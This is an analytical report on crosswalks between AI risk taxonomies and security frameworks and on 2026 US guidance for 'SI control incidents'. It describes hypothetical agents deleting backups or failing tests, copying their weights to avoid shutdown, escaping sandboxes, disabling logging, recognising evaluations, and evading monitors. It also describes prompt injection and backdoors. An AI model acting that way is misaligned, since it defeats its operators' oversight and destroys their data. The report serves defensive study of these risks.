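A filled cell shows that a mapper considered two items related, but the mapper may have misread either or both. CoSAI's document explains the code "MS" in the AI RMF as "Manage", but NIST uses it for Measure. One row maps CoSAI's access management control to MS-2.11, with the rationale "Access controls and authentication". In NIST's framework, MS-2.11 is about evaluating fairness and bias. A company that followed this row would do a worthwhile evaluation but would not address who can delete its database.

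The web application for OWASP's crosswalk lets a company select the frameworks it uses and see a coverage score, which can be misleading even if the individual mappings are accurate. In the April version, the lowest validation level, "Self-Assessed", only required the company to tick boxes. The highest, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so a company could reach it without any evidence about ASI10.

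The application accepted as evidence both results from automated attack tools and compliance reports that one of the project's own scripts generates from the mapping data. These reports can show that a control appears in the crosswalk, but not that it works. LAAF, one of the test suites, simulates an attack in six stages, none of which maps to ASI10, but the project separately provides 50 written test cases across the ten agentic risks.

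A coverage percentage is more useful when its publisher also lists the items behind it, as *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on software that screens agents for risky behaviour, does. Its taxonomy covers eight of the ten risks in OWASP's LLM list, including excessive agency, and six of the ten in the agentic list. The itemised table shows that ASI10 (rogue agents), T7 and T13 are not covered. Someone who saw only that excessive agency was covered might wrongly assume that rogue agents were too.

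*The Agent Incident Registry* goes further by recording the reason for every mapping and setting a rule for the evidence each code requires. Its rule for ASI10 is broad, but readers can inspect it and disagree.

Testers would get better evidence about a control against rogue agents by trying it on an agent with both a motive and an opportunity to go rogue. A tester could give the cost-cutting agent a target it can meet only by deleting backups, then check whether the control stops the agent. The result would be hard to interpret if the agent recognised the test and left the backups alone.

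## The MIT and IBM risk collections mapped to security frameworks

OWASP's lists are deliberately short, so a risk can be missing just because ten others seemed more urgent. MIT and IBM maintain much larger collections that combine many published lists. MIT's also records what causes each risk, which makes it possible to predict which risks a security framework will cover.

### What the MIT repository contains

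Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* how they built MIT's repository. They looked for documents that classify AI risks, screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records they found, and kept 43 documents. They later added another 31 that experts suggested. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version has 1,725, from 74 documents.

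Slattery and colleagues classify these risks both by cause and by domain. The causal taxonomy has three parts, each with an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, such as misinformation and socioeconomic harm, which divide into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.1 covers misalignment, and 2.2 covers the security of AI systems:

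| | Subdomain 7.1 | Subdomain 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Typical contents | Reward hacking, resistance to shutdown | Data poisoning, jailbreaks, flaws in software tools |
| Share of classified risks | 7% | 7% |
| Share of documents | 49% | 34% |

The subdomains for misalignment and for attacks on AI systems each contain roughly 100 risks, and more documents mention misalignment than attacks. A lack of published descriptions therefore would not explain why a security crosswalk has no row for misalignment.

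The comparison is limited because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, which probably removed many lists devoted to security. They also measured how often documents mention a risk, not how likely or severe it is.

Unlike ATLAS and OWASP's lists, the repository has direct counterparts to all six alignment concepts. The short description of 7.1 names reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and power-seeking. A longer description covers evaluation awareness and scheming by describing a system that detects when people are evaluating it, keeps appearing aligned and hides its real objectives. The repository lists loss of control as a separate risk.

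However, category 7.1 is very broad. It would include both a coding agent that deletes failing tests and a superhuman system that people can no longer shut down. A company would need quite different safeguards for the two, so a crosswalk that used only the category would help it little.

### What the causal taxonomy predicts

Security frameworks typically start from a person who intends to do harm. A mapping from the repository to such a framework should therefore keep mainly the risks that have a human, intentional cause. Adding up the published shares across all three options for timing gives these approximate totals:

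| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 12% |

Some of these totals are slightly low because Slattery and colleagues don't print shares below 2%.

On this prediction, a strictly attacker-based framework would keep about 23% of the risks. It would exclude the 20% that an AI system causes unintentionally and the 8% that an AI system causes intentionally, the category where scheming would fit best.

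The real overlap will differ from 23%. Some human, intentional risks are not attacks on AI systems. For example, a person who blackmails someone with a fake image is misusing a system that is working properly, and a framework for protecting AI systems may not cover that. Conversely, OWASP's entry on excessive agency applies whatever the cause, so it can also cover accidents. The prediction fits ATLAS better than it fits OWASP.

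Alignment failures are also hard to classify by intent, because the definition does not specify whose goal counts. When the coding agent deletes failing tests, one reviewer could mark the risk as intentional because the agent was aiming for a passing build, while another could mark it as unintentional because the developer did not expect the deletion. Slattery and colleagues give an AI system programmed to deceive as one example of an intentional risk, but there the intention is the programmer's.

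There is some evidence that coders disagree. Slattery and colleagues include IBM's list among their 74 documents and mark none of its risks as intentional. But IBM links its entry for evasion attacks (altering an input to fool a model) to MIT's "intentional" category. The two teams may have used different editions of the list. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify risks the same way, so the 23% is only a rough guide.

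### How IBM links one list to another

IBM's collection is software called Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM has since renamed AI Atlas Nexus. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes it as holding nine taxonomies, including IBM's own AI Risk Atlas, the MIT repository and NIST's list. The software's download page, IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, also mentions OWASP's list for LLM applications, but not the agentic list that contains ASI10.

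The software stores the lists and the links between them separately:

1. A structured text file holds each taxonomy, with an identifier, name and description for each risk.
2. Tables in the SSSOM format link risks in different taxonomies and give the type of match.
3. Scripts convert the tables into a form that the software can load into a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries.

IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* prints some of the results. These are among the links for two IBM risks:

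| IBM risk | Linked entry | Type of match |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | NIST: information security | Broad |
| Evasion attack | MIT: subdomain 2.2, system security | Related |
| Evasion attack | MIT: human; intentional; after deployment | Related |
| Impact on the environment | NIST: environmental impacts | Exact |
| Impact on the environment | MIT: subdomain 6.6, environmental harm | Related |

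The evasion attack fits the prediction well. Its cause is human and intentional, and it has an obvious place in both NIST's list and MIT's.

The environmental entry is more surprising because IBM treats its own risk as interchangeable with NIST's but only as related to MIT's, although all three are about much the same thing. The printed record for toxic output also uses "related" for its links to MIT's categories. A "related" link between 7.1 and an OWASP or NIST entry would show only that the two have some connection.

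Nexus can't show how many of the roughly 100 risks in 7.1 match a risk in another list, because IBM stores MIT's repository as subdomains and causal categories instead of individual risks. This is also why Nexus held 556 risks in total in November 2025, fewer than a third of the number in MIT's repository alone. Any match would apply to the whole of 7.1, so if someone linked it to OWASP's "excessive agency", a reader could not tell whether they thought the entry covered only power-seeking or scheming too.

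The entry for MIT's "AI" category, which covers risks that an AI system causes, links to 17 risks in IBM's atlas, such as hallucination, biased decisions, toxic output and incomplete advice. None of the 17 is one of the six alignment concepts, but the atlas may still cover some of those concepts elsewhere. A summary on the Digital Government Hub website describes the atlas as also covering AI agents, and some of the atlas's entries may have no link to MIT's causal categories.

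Some of the 17 links are doubtful. One is for personal information in a prompt, which is normally there because a person typed it. Searching the atlas for alignment risks can also mislead, because IBM's "value alignment" group includes toxic output, which a chatbot can produce without pursuing any goal of its own.

### Who proposes a match and who checks it

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* gives contributors three ways to propose a match. They can write it by hand, use software to find risks with similar meanings by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the descriptions), or use a language model to assess whether two risks might be related.

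IBM labels both automatic methods experimental. Its sample script runs them and puts all the proposals into one file, including those that only one method produced. The sample settings allow some randomness in the language model's answers, so a second run could produce different proposals.

Similar wording can easily cause false matches in a method of this kind. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of knowledge about weapons, and software that compares descriptions might match this with an agent that nobody can stop. The software is just as likely to miss related risks that are worded differently. "Deletes failing tests" is an example of "satisfies the literal objective", but the two descriptions share no important words.

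People therefore have to check the proposals. IBM calls for "essential human verification" before anyone loads a mapping into the graph, and IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* includes the same step. Neither guide explains what makes a match correct or asks for a second reviewer. The SSSOM format lets contributors record their name, the date, a justification and a comment, so a later reader can find out whether a person wrote the match.

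Most users will see these links through a simpler interface. In Vejsbjerg and colleagues' demonstration, a user describes an application and chooses a taxonomy. A language model then selects the risks that seem to apply, and the user reviews them. For each risk, the tool shows its definition and any related risks, controls and benchmarks. The sample application is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and the results include data privacy and confabulation.

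The choice of taxonomy limits which risks the tool can find. If a company describes its coding agent and chooses NIST's twelve generative AI risks, the initial results can't include specification gaming because NIST removed it from the list. It could appear only as a related risk, and only if somebody had linked it to one of the twelve.

### MIT's collection of 831 mitigations

Companies also need to know what to do about these risks, so researchers at MIT have collected mitigations, which are actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes 831 mitigations that the team extracted from 13 documents. The team sorted all but 16 of them into 23 subcategories.

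The team had planned to rely heavily on AI assistants for this work, but the assistants sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one or made some up. The team therefore checked the extracted mitigations against the documents by hand. IBM's contributors can expect similar errors when a language model proposes matches.

Only one of the 23 subcategories, Model Alignment, is directly about making AI systems follow human values and intentions. Several others could limit the effects of a failure. The examples below come from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, and the last column applies them to the agent that deletes backups to cut cloud costs:

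| Subcategory | Example | Possible effect on the cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Safety Decision Frameworks | Conditions for pausing deployment | Delays its release if it fails a test |
| 2.2 Model Alignment | Training on human feedback | Teaches it that saving money doesn't justify losing data |
| 2.3 Model Safety Engineering | Restrictions on capabilities | Blocks the command to delete |
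| 3.1 Testing & Auditing | Red teaming | Reveals the behaviour early, unless the agent recognises the test |
| 3.5 Post-deployment Monitoring | Tracking what a system does in use | Alerts staff to the deletions |
| 3.6 Incident Response & Recovery | Emergency shutdown | Stops the agent but can't restore the backups |

Model Alignment is the only one of these that tries to change the agent's goals, but it can also go wrong. A model that learns from human approval can game that approval, and Slattery and colleagues note that some fine-tuning methods encourage sycophancy.

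The documents rarely mention Model Alignment. The MIT team highlights this gap and calls such measures fundamentally important for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. By contrast, 127 mitigations come under Testing & Auditing and 125 under Risk Management, together about 30% of the total. The team cautions that a category's frequency does not show how important it is or how widely companies have adopted it. Several of the 13 documents are also mainly about governance, so they would tend to cover audits and procedures more than training methods.

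MIT places Model Alignment under "Technical & Security Controls", beside measures against the theft of model weights. One could reasonably take this as support for treating alignment as part of security. However, 2.2 refers to Model Alignment in MIT's mitigation taxonomy and to system security in its risk taxonomy, so joining the two tables by number would wrongly pair attacks on AI systems with training in human values.

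Many of the entries could not be joined by content either, because the MIT team found that many mitigations came without any statement of which risk they were for. The team called for a mapping between risks and mitigations. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), MIT researchers and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have since classified more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, among other things. This classification can show whether a law mentions misalignment, but not whether a particular security control would help against it.

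### From AIR 2024 to NIST through control identifiers

Heo, Kang and Choi (2025), in *Aligning AI-Driven Cyber Threat with Policy Responses*, propose a more direct route from specific risks to official guidance. They start from AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risks compiled from government and company policies. They link these risks to the three types in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise), and then to actions in the AI RMF.

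The links are based on the US Defense Information Systems Agency's Control Correlation Identifiers, which connect broad security requirements to specific technical tasks. Heo and colleagues add their own identifiers for AI. They illustrate the method with two crimes. In one, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a deepfake video call to impersonate a chief financial officer and obtained $25 million. In the other, criminals used Anthropic's Claude to automate ransomware attacks on 17 organisations.

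| Stage | Deepfake fraud | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 risk | 157, impersonating others | 21, other unauthorised actions on behalf of users |
| First identifier | CCI-AI-001 | CCI-AI-005 |
| NIST attack type | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| Second identifier | CCI-AI-0004 | CCI-AI-0006 |
| AI RMF action | Manage 1.3: plan responses to high-priority risks | Manage 2.4: be able to disengage or deactivate a system |

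Both crimes have the same NIST attack type but lead to different actions, so the difference must come from the second identifier. Heo and colleagues give no rule for choosing that identifier. Another analyst could follow the same steps with the ransomware case and arrive at Manage 1.3.

The deepfake fraud also fits the middle stage badly. NIST's attack types describe attacks on AI systems, but the fraudsters instead used working AI tools to deceive people.

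Heo and colleagues do not provide a full table for the 314 risks, and they describe their framework as still conceptual. They also do not include any failure without an attacker. That omission may partly reflect AIR 2024's basis in government and company policies, which often concern what people may do with AI. Slattery and colleagues coded a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng, evidently AIR 2024, and recorded no risks from it under 7.1 or anywhere else in the AI system safety domain. Even if AIR 2024 did include an alignment failure, NIST's three attack types would exclude it.

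Manage 2.4 would help against a rogue agent, such as the cost-cutting agent, because it calls for ways to deactivate systems whose behaviour is inconsistent with their intended use. But a user of this framework reaches Manage 2.4 only after classifying the event as an attack.

The MIT collections and this chain compare as follows:

| Concept | MIT risk repository | MIT mitigation taxonomy | AIR 2024 to NIST |
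|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Direct: reward hacking | Partial: alignment training | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Direct: named in 7.1 | Partial: alignment training | None |
| Scheming | Direct: hiding misaligned objectives | Partial: monitoring | None |
| Evaluation awareness | Direct: detecting an evaluation | None | None |
| Power-seeking | Direct: named in 7.1 | Partial: restricted capabilities | None |
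| Loss of control | Direct: a risk of that name | Partial: emergency shutdown | Partial: deactivation, after an attack |

### Two records in PromptRiskDB

PromptRiskDB is a website that connects MIT's risks to ATLAS techniques. Its record for *Loss of control* has no linked techniques or mitigations. The site links risks to mitigations through techniques, so a risk that no attack technique causes can't have a mitigation there. ATLAS contains a mitigation called "Generative AI Model Alignment", but a reader who started from *Loss of control* wouldn't reach it by following the site's links.

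However, the zeros are weak evidence about ATLAS. The site lists no author and gives no criteria for linking a risk to a technique. Even its record *Security threats*, which has a human, intentional cause, is linked to only one technique and no mitigations. ATLAS has around 100 techniques for attacking AI systems, so a low count may mean that the linking is incomplete.

### Three reasons a risk can vanish

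An empty cell in a crosswalk can mean that a risk is outside the other framework's scope or that its description is too abstract to match. A risk can also be missed even when its cell is filled, if the mapper has matched it to something narrower. Each of these problems needs a different solution.

A risk is out of scope if the other framework would exclude it however precisely someone described it. An analyst could record when the coding agent deleted the tests, which files it removed and which command it used, but ATLAS would still have no place for the event because nobody attacked anything. The mapper has to look in another framework, such as OWASP's agentic list.

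Abstraction is easier to fix. PromptRiskDB's record on loss of control describes a society that can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm. No single technique or safeguard corresponds to that description, but a mapper can break it into events, such as an agent copying itself to another server and the copy continuing to run after staff revoke the agent's credentials. Controls on outgoing network traffic would be relevant to the first event but would do little once the copy existed.

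Rewriting a risk in this way also helps show whether it has few or no matches because its description is too abstract or because it is outside the framework's scope. If a concrete version still has no match, the framework probably doesn't cover that type of risk. The "security threats" record is within scope, since people cause it on purpose. But its description combines cyberattacks, weapon development and security breaches in one phrase, so it more likely matched only one technique because it is too abstract. Slattery and colleagues also found some descriptions in their source documents too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and left them out.

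Matching a risk to a narrower one is the hardest problem to notice, and it affects security risks too. NIST's generative AI profile has a risk called information security, and IBM places evasion attacks inside it. However, Slattery and colleagues record nothing from the profile under subdomain 2.2, which covers attacks against AI systems. They do record something under 4.2, which covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. If they put information security there, their coding of that risk includes hacking made easier by AI but omits attacks on AI systems.

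When a crosswalk pairs loss of control with a shutdown mechanism, the match can be incomplete because the mechanism may not reach every copy of the agent. The mapper should mark the match as narrow and put the remaining cases in a separate row, using SSSOM's "NoTermFound" if nothing in the other framework covers them.

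## US and allied guidance on agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". NSA, a US intelligence agency, and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, mostly deal with attackers, but these practices cover incidents that no attacker causes.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). They followed a summer in which several companies' agents escaped from test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

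### What counts as an SI control incident

An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

The operator's limits can be implicit, which is important for specification gaming. Nobody told the cost-cutting agent in the OWASP example to leave the backups alone, because nobody expected it to delete them. If only explicit rules counted, a company would have to anticipate every harmful shortcut. But people can disagree about what an operator implicitly ruled out, particularly when the agent had permission to do what it did.

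The definition sets no threshold for "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work, and for now advise each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and scoring. Deleting one test from a hobbyist's game is presumably too minor to count, but two developers could easily disagree about less trivial cases. The number of incidents each reports would then be a poor measure of whose agents behave better.

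California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escapes from a test environment and staff catch it before anyone gets hurt, the escape is a control incident under the federal guidance but probably not a critical safety incident in California, unless the agent also deceived its developer.

The agencies have a separate term, "SI control near-miss", for an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. For example, an agent might try to reach an outside server and be blocked by a gateway. The agencies say near-misses may reveal weaknesses in controls, security measures or processes. A near-miss can also be evidence about the agent. If the agent tried forty different routes to the server, its developer has reason to worry about it even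 though the gateway worked.

### Why prompt injection and backdoors are excluded

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies explain that actions caused by an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually triggered by a particular input.) If an assistant leaks files because a malicious email told it to, the leak therefore counts as instructed, even though the instruction didn't come from the operator.

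This exclusion helps incident responders. After a prompt injection, they can block the malicious message, look for its sender and warn other likely victims. When an agent acts without instruction, those steps achieve nothing, and investigators have to examine the agent, its task and perhaps its training.

CISA deals separately with agents that act on instructions. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes an alert from 30 November about tools that attackers use to run intrusions with AI agents. According to CISA, these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. An agent might find and exploit a flaw in a server in exactly the same way whether or not somebody asked it to.

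That can be difficult to establish, and the definition leaves some awkward cases:

- **Hidden instructions:** A well-hidden backdoor can make an action look spontaneous. Investigators may have to treat an event as a control incident until they find the backdoor.
- **Mixed causes:** A malicious email tells an assistant to forward one file, and the assistant then disables its own logging, which the email did not mention. The agencies say only that an injected action is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the disabled logging could still qualify.
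- **Ordinary users:** A customer asks a shop's agent for a refund that the shop doesn't allow, and the agent pays it. The customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the payment is uninstructed. This matters less in training, where the developer usually gives the instructions.
- **Bad instructions:** An operator tells an agent to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year, and the backups are among them. The operator directed the deletion, so this isn't a control incident, even though the agent satisfied the literal instruction and defeated its purpose.

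NSA (2026) announced the guidance with a looser definition of control incidents: significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". This would include the deleted backups in the last example, because the user did not want to lose them. It would also include the files leaked after a prompt injection, which the full guidance excludes. A company that bases its incident reports on the press release would therefore collect a different set of events.

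### How a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident

NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes partly from US law, covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of laws, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

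The agencies distinguish the two by the role each definition gives to a system. In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the problem. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or some information is the target. An event can have both a source and a target, so the same event can belong to both categories:

| Event | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
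| A malicious email makes an assistant leak its user's files | No: an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| An employee sells a customer database | No: no agent is involved | Yes |
| An agent moves a robot arm in a way its operator has not authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent tries to break into a server, but a gateway stops it | Near-miss | Possibly, if the threat was imminent |

The two categories overlap but neither contains the other, so the right relation in IR 8477's notation is "intersects with". A company with a good plan for cybersecurity incidents would be prepared for some control incidents but could overlook the robot arm.

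The overlap may be larger than the agencies suggest. They list unauthorised financial transactions among control incidents outside "cyber domains", but if a company's acceptable use policy forbids agents to spend money, such a transaction violates the policy and could also meet the older definition. Another of their examples is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, which most security teams would probably treat as an ordinary intrusion.

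### The ten practices

The agencies divide the practices into five stages. The last column of the table below applies them to an invented case in which an agent under test tries to copy its weights to an outside server.

| Stage | Key practices | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and personnel readiness | Restrict the agent to approved network addresses and rehearse a shutdown |
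| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Notice the transfer, having checked that the agent can't alter the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Save the records, stop the agent and search for copies |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Close the route the agent used |
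| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell the server's owner, then the authorities, then other developers |

The stages resemble the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). "Prepare" combines Govern, Identify and Protect, while Detect, Respond and Recover keep their names. The CSF has no separate function for "Report" and puts communication about incidents under Respond and Recover.

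Some of the preparations treat the agent much as a security team would treat an intruder. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist, especially channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. MITRE's ATLAS lists persistence as an adversary's goal, but this advice covers agents that persist with no adversary involved.

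Detection depends partly on other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. This reliance makes practice 4 important, because AI monitors, like OWASP's watchdog agents, can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that containment requires detection.

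Shutting an agent down is also a management decision, since it can interrupt an expensive training run. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline, and for executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. These policies go further than the general control that the Secure Controls Framework pairs with NIST's advice on deactivation, because they require a company to decide when to stop.

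The three reporting practices serve different purposes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange that helps developers learn from each other. Practice 9 is close to incident reporting, and practice 10 is close to information sharing. Near-misses would be particularly useful to share, because other developers could fix the same weakness before an agent exploits it. However, the federal practices are voluntary, and a developer that publishes its near-misses may look worse than one that does not.

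### Recommendations and their CSF references

The agencies put CSF codes beside many of their specific recommendations, which makes the guidance a crosswalk as well. These are the thirteen from 1.1 to 2.3:

| Recommendation | CSF 2.0 reference | What the CSF item is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit an agent's access to what its tasks need | PR.AA-05 | Managing access permissions, including least privilege |
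| 1.2 Use single-use infrastructure and limit communication between agents | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks from unauthorised access and usage |
| 1.3 Tell agents the task's scope, bounds and rules | None | – |
| 1.4 Restrict ways for an agent to persist or communicate without authorisation | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 | Using threats and vulnerabilities to understand risk; protecting networks |
| 1.5 Limit network access, preferably to an approved list | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks |
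| 1.6 Adopt a control policy with responses to defined scenarios and automated enforcement | None | – |
| 1.7 Build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity | RS.MI-01 | Containing incidents |
| 1.8 Expect agents to exploit weaknesses | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 | Understanding risk; choosing responses to it |
| 1.9 Test control measures, using both people and AI systems | ID.IM-02 | Learning from security tests and exercises |
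| 1.10 Follow good engineering practices | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 | Protecting stored data; developing software securely |
| 2.1 Set criteria and severity scores for incidents | ID.RA-06, RS.MA-03 | Choosing responses to risk; categorising and prioritising incidents |
| 2.2 Run drills and simulations | ID.IM-02 | Learning from security tests and exercises |
| 2.3 Create channels for outsiders to report incidents | None | – |

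Ten of the thirteen recommendations have a CSF code. Two of the other three, those on the control policy and on reports from outsiders, cite NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of workshop slides, describes the current edition of that guide as a "CSF Community Profile", an adaptation of the CSF for incident response teams. Both recommendations are therefore indirectly linked to the framework.

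Only recommendation 1.3, on giving agents clear instructions, has no reference of any kind, though it most directly concerns what the agent is supposed to do. The CSF has items on telling people about policies and training them to work securely, but the agencies did not cite them here. They may have thought that prompting an agent is too unlike training staff.

Clear instructions would help with some alignment failures. If the cost-cutting agent misread its task, an instruction to keep the backups might be enough. It would do less to stop an agent that understands the rule but has learned to pursue savings anyway. It would still make the limit explicit, leaving less room to argue afterwards about whether an incident occurred.

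The agencies do not state how each recommendation relates to its CSF item. Recommendation 1.1, for example, is close to a subset of PR.AA-05, because it applies least privilege to agents, while the CSF item covers access permissions for the whole organisation. A company that already applies PR.AA-05 to its agents' accounts has implemented much of Recommendation 1.1.

The references to PR.IR-01 are less reassuring. A company can make good progress on that item by keeping intruders out of its network, but recommendation 1.5 is about containing an agent. A firewall that blocks every unknown incoming connection may still allow almost any outgoing one. "Intersects with" is therefore the better label, and the company would have to check its outgoing traffic before counting its earlier work toward recommendation 1.5.

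Recommendation 1.7 maps to RS.MI-01 because a mechanism for terminating an agent helps contain an incident. Copies of the agent on other machines could survive termination, so a company also needs recommendation 1.4, which restricts the channels for making copies.

### Changes in wording during 2026

In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The request covered attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. It also covered models that might harm security without adversarial input, for example through specification gaming or by otherwise pursuing misaligned objectives. Less than two years earlier, NIST had removed mis-specified goals from the risks in its generative AI profile.

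By October, the definition of a control incident used neither term. Other documents from the same period describe similar failures in other words:

| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's request for information | January | Specification gaming; misaligned objectives |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | September | Misalignment incidents |
| The ten key practices | October | Uninstructed actions |
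| NSA's announcement of the practices | October | Actions outside the user's intent |
| NIST's summary of IR 8621 | November | Misuse, malfunction or unintended actions |

OpenAI's term, "misalignment incident," refers to a cause. It comes from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. The agencies' term, "control incident," refers to a breach of the operator's limits. It is easier to apply on the first day, before anyone knows the cause, but it gives investigators less reason to keep looking for the cause once the sandbox is secure.

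*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), a news article, adds the term "rogue AI agent incidents". This term overlaps with OWASP's "Rogue Agents" but is not equivalent to it, because OWASP's category includes agents that an attacker has compromised, while the agencies treat an attacker's orders as instructions.

IR 8621 is NIST's report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes it as covering attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. An action can be unintended even when the agent was instructed to take it, as when an agent follows a badly worded order to delete old files. Agents can also act without instruction in ways their operators may welcome, such as fixing an extra bug.

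The workshop's background helps explain why the agencies relied so heavily on existing cybersecurity practice. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices". That doctrine is mostly about attacks. Nelson's slides show AI as the victim or target of an incident, or as a deceiver that serves an attacker (by writing better phishing messages) or a defender (as a decoy). Both deceiver roles involve deceiving on someone else's behalf, whereas a scheming agent would deceive for a goal of its own.

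In another presentation, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divided AI failures into intentional ones, such as backdoors and data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. The agencies later drew a similar line between instructed and uninstructed actions. In-Q-Tel's division fits scheming badly because it classes unauthorised decisions as unintentional, while an agent that secretly disables its monitoring does so deliberately.

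NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and explore new resources for model developers. The update would be an opportunity to add the missing causes, since incident response teams in all kinds of organisations use the guide.

### The agent's reasons for acting

The definition of a control incident has a partial counterpart for every one of the six alignment concepts, because each can lead an agent to break its operator's limits:

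| Concept | Counterpart in the definition | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Partial: shortcuts that break explicit or implicit limits | Minor shortcuts, and harmful actions that the instructions called for |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Partial: actions that break a limit | A wrong goal that has not yet led to such an action |
| Scheming | Partial: covert actions that defeat oversight | The hidden goal |
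| Evaluation awareness | Partial: failing a test on purpose might undermine oversight | Recognising the test |
| Power-seeking | Partial: taking access the operator withheld | Gaining influence by permitted means |
| Loss of control | Partial: an agent that escapes its limits | Loss of control that an attacker causes |

NIST's January request explicitly names specification gaming. Its phrase "misaligned objectives" only partly covers goal misgeneralisation and scheming, because it does not distinguish a goal learned incorrectly in training from one that the model hides.

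The agencies' focus on actions is sensible in an emergency, but the agent's reasons matter when staff consider restarting it. Practice 7 makes containment the condition for resuming. Better containment may be enough if the agent found an open connection by accident while looking for a file. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will resume with the same aim and may look for another route.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published guidance on agents in May 2026. According to the commentary *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, the guidance recommends logging an agent's internal reasoning, decisions, tool calls and use of memory, as well as its prompts and responses. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to those logs from their own environment. If the agent that copied its weights had first written that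 it wanted to avoid a shutdown, these logs would give investigators evidence of a motive, which a network log can't provide.

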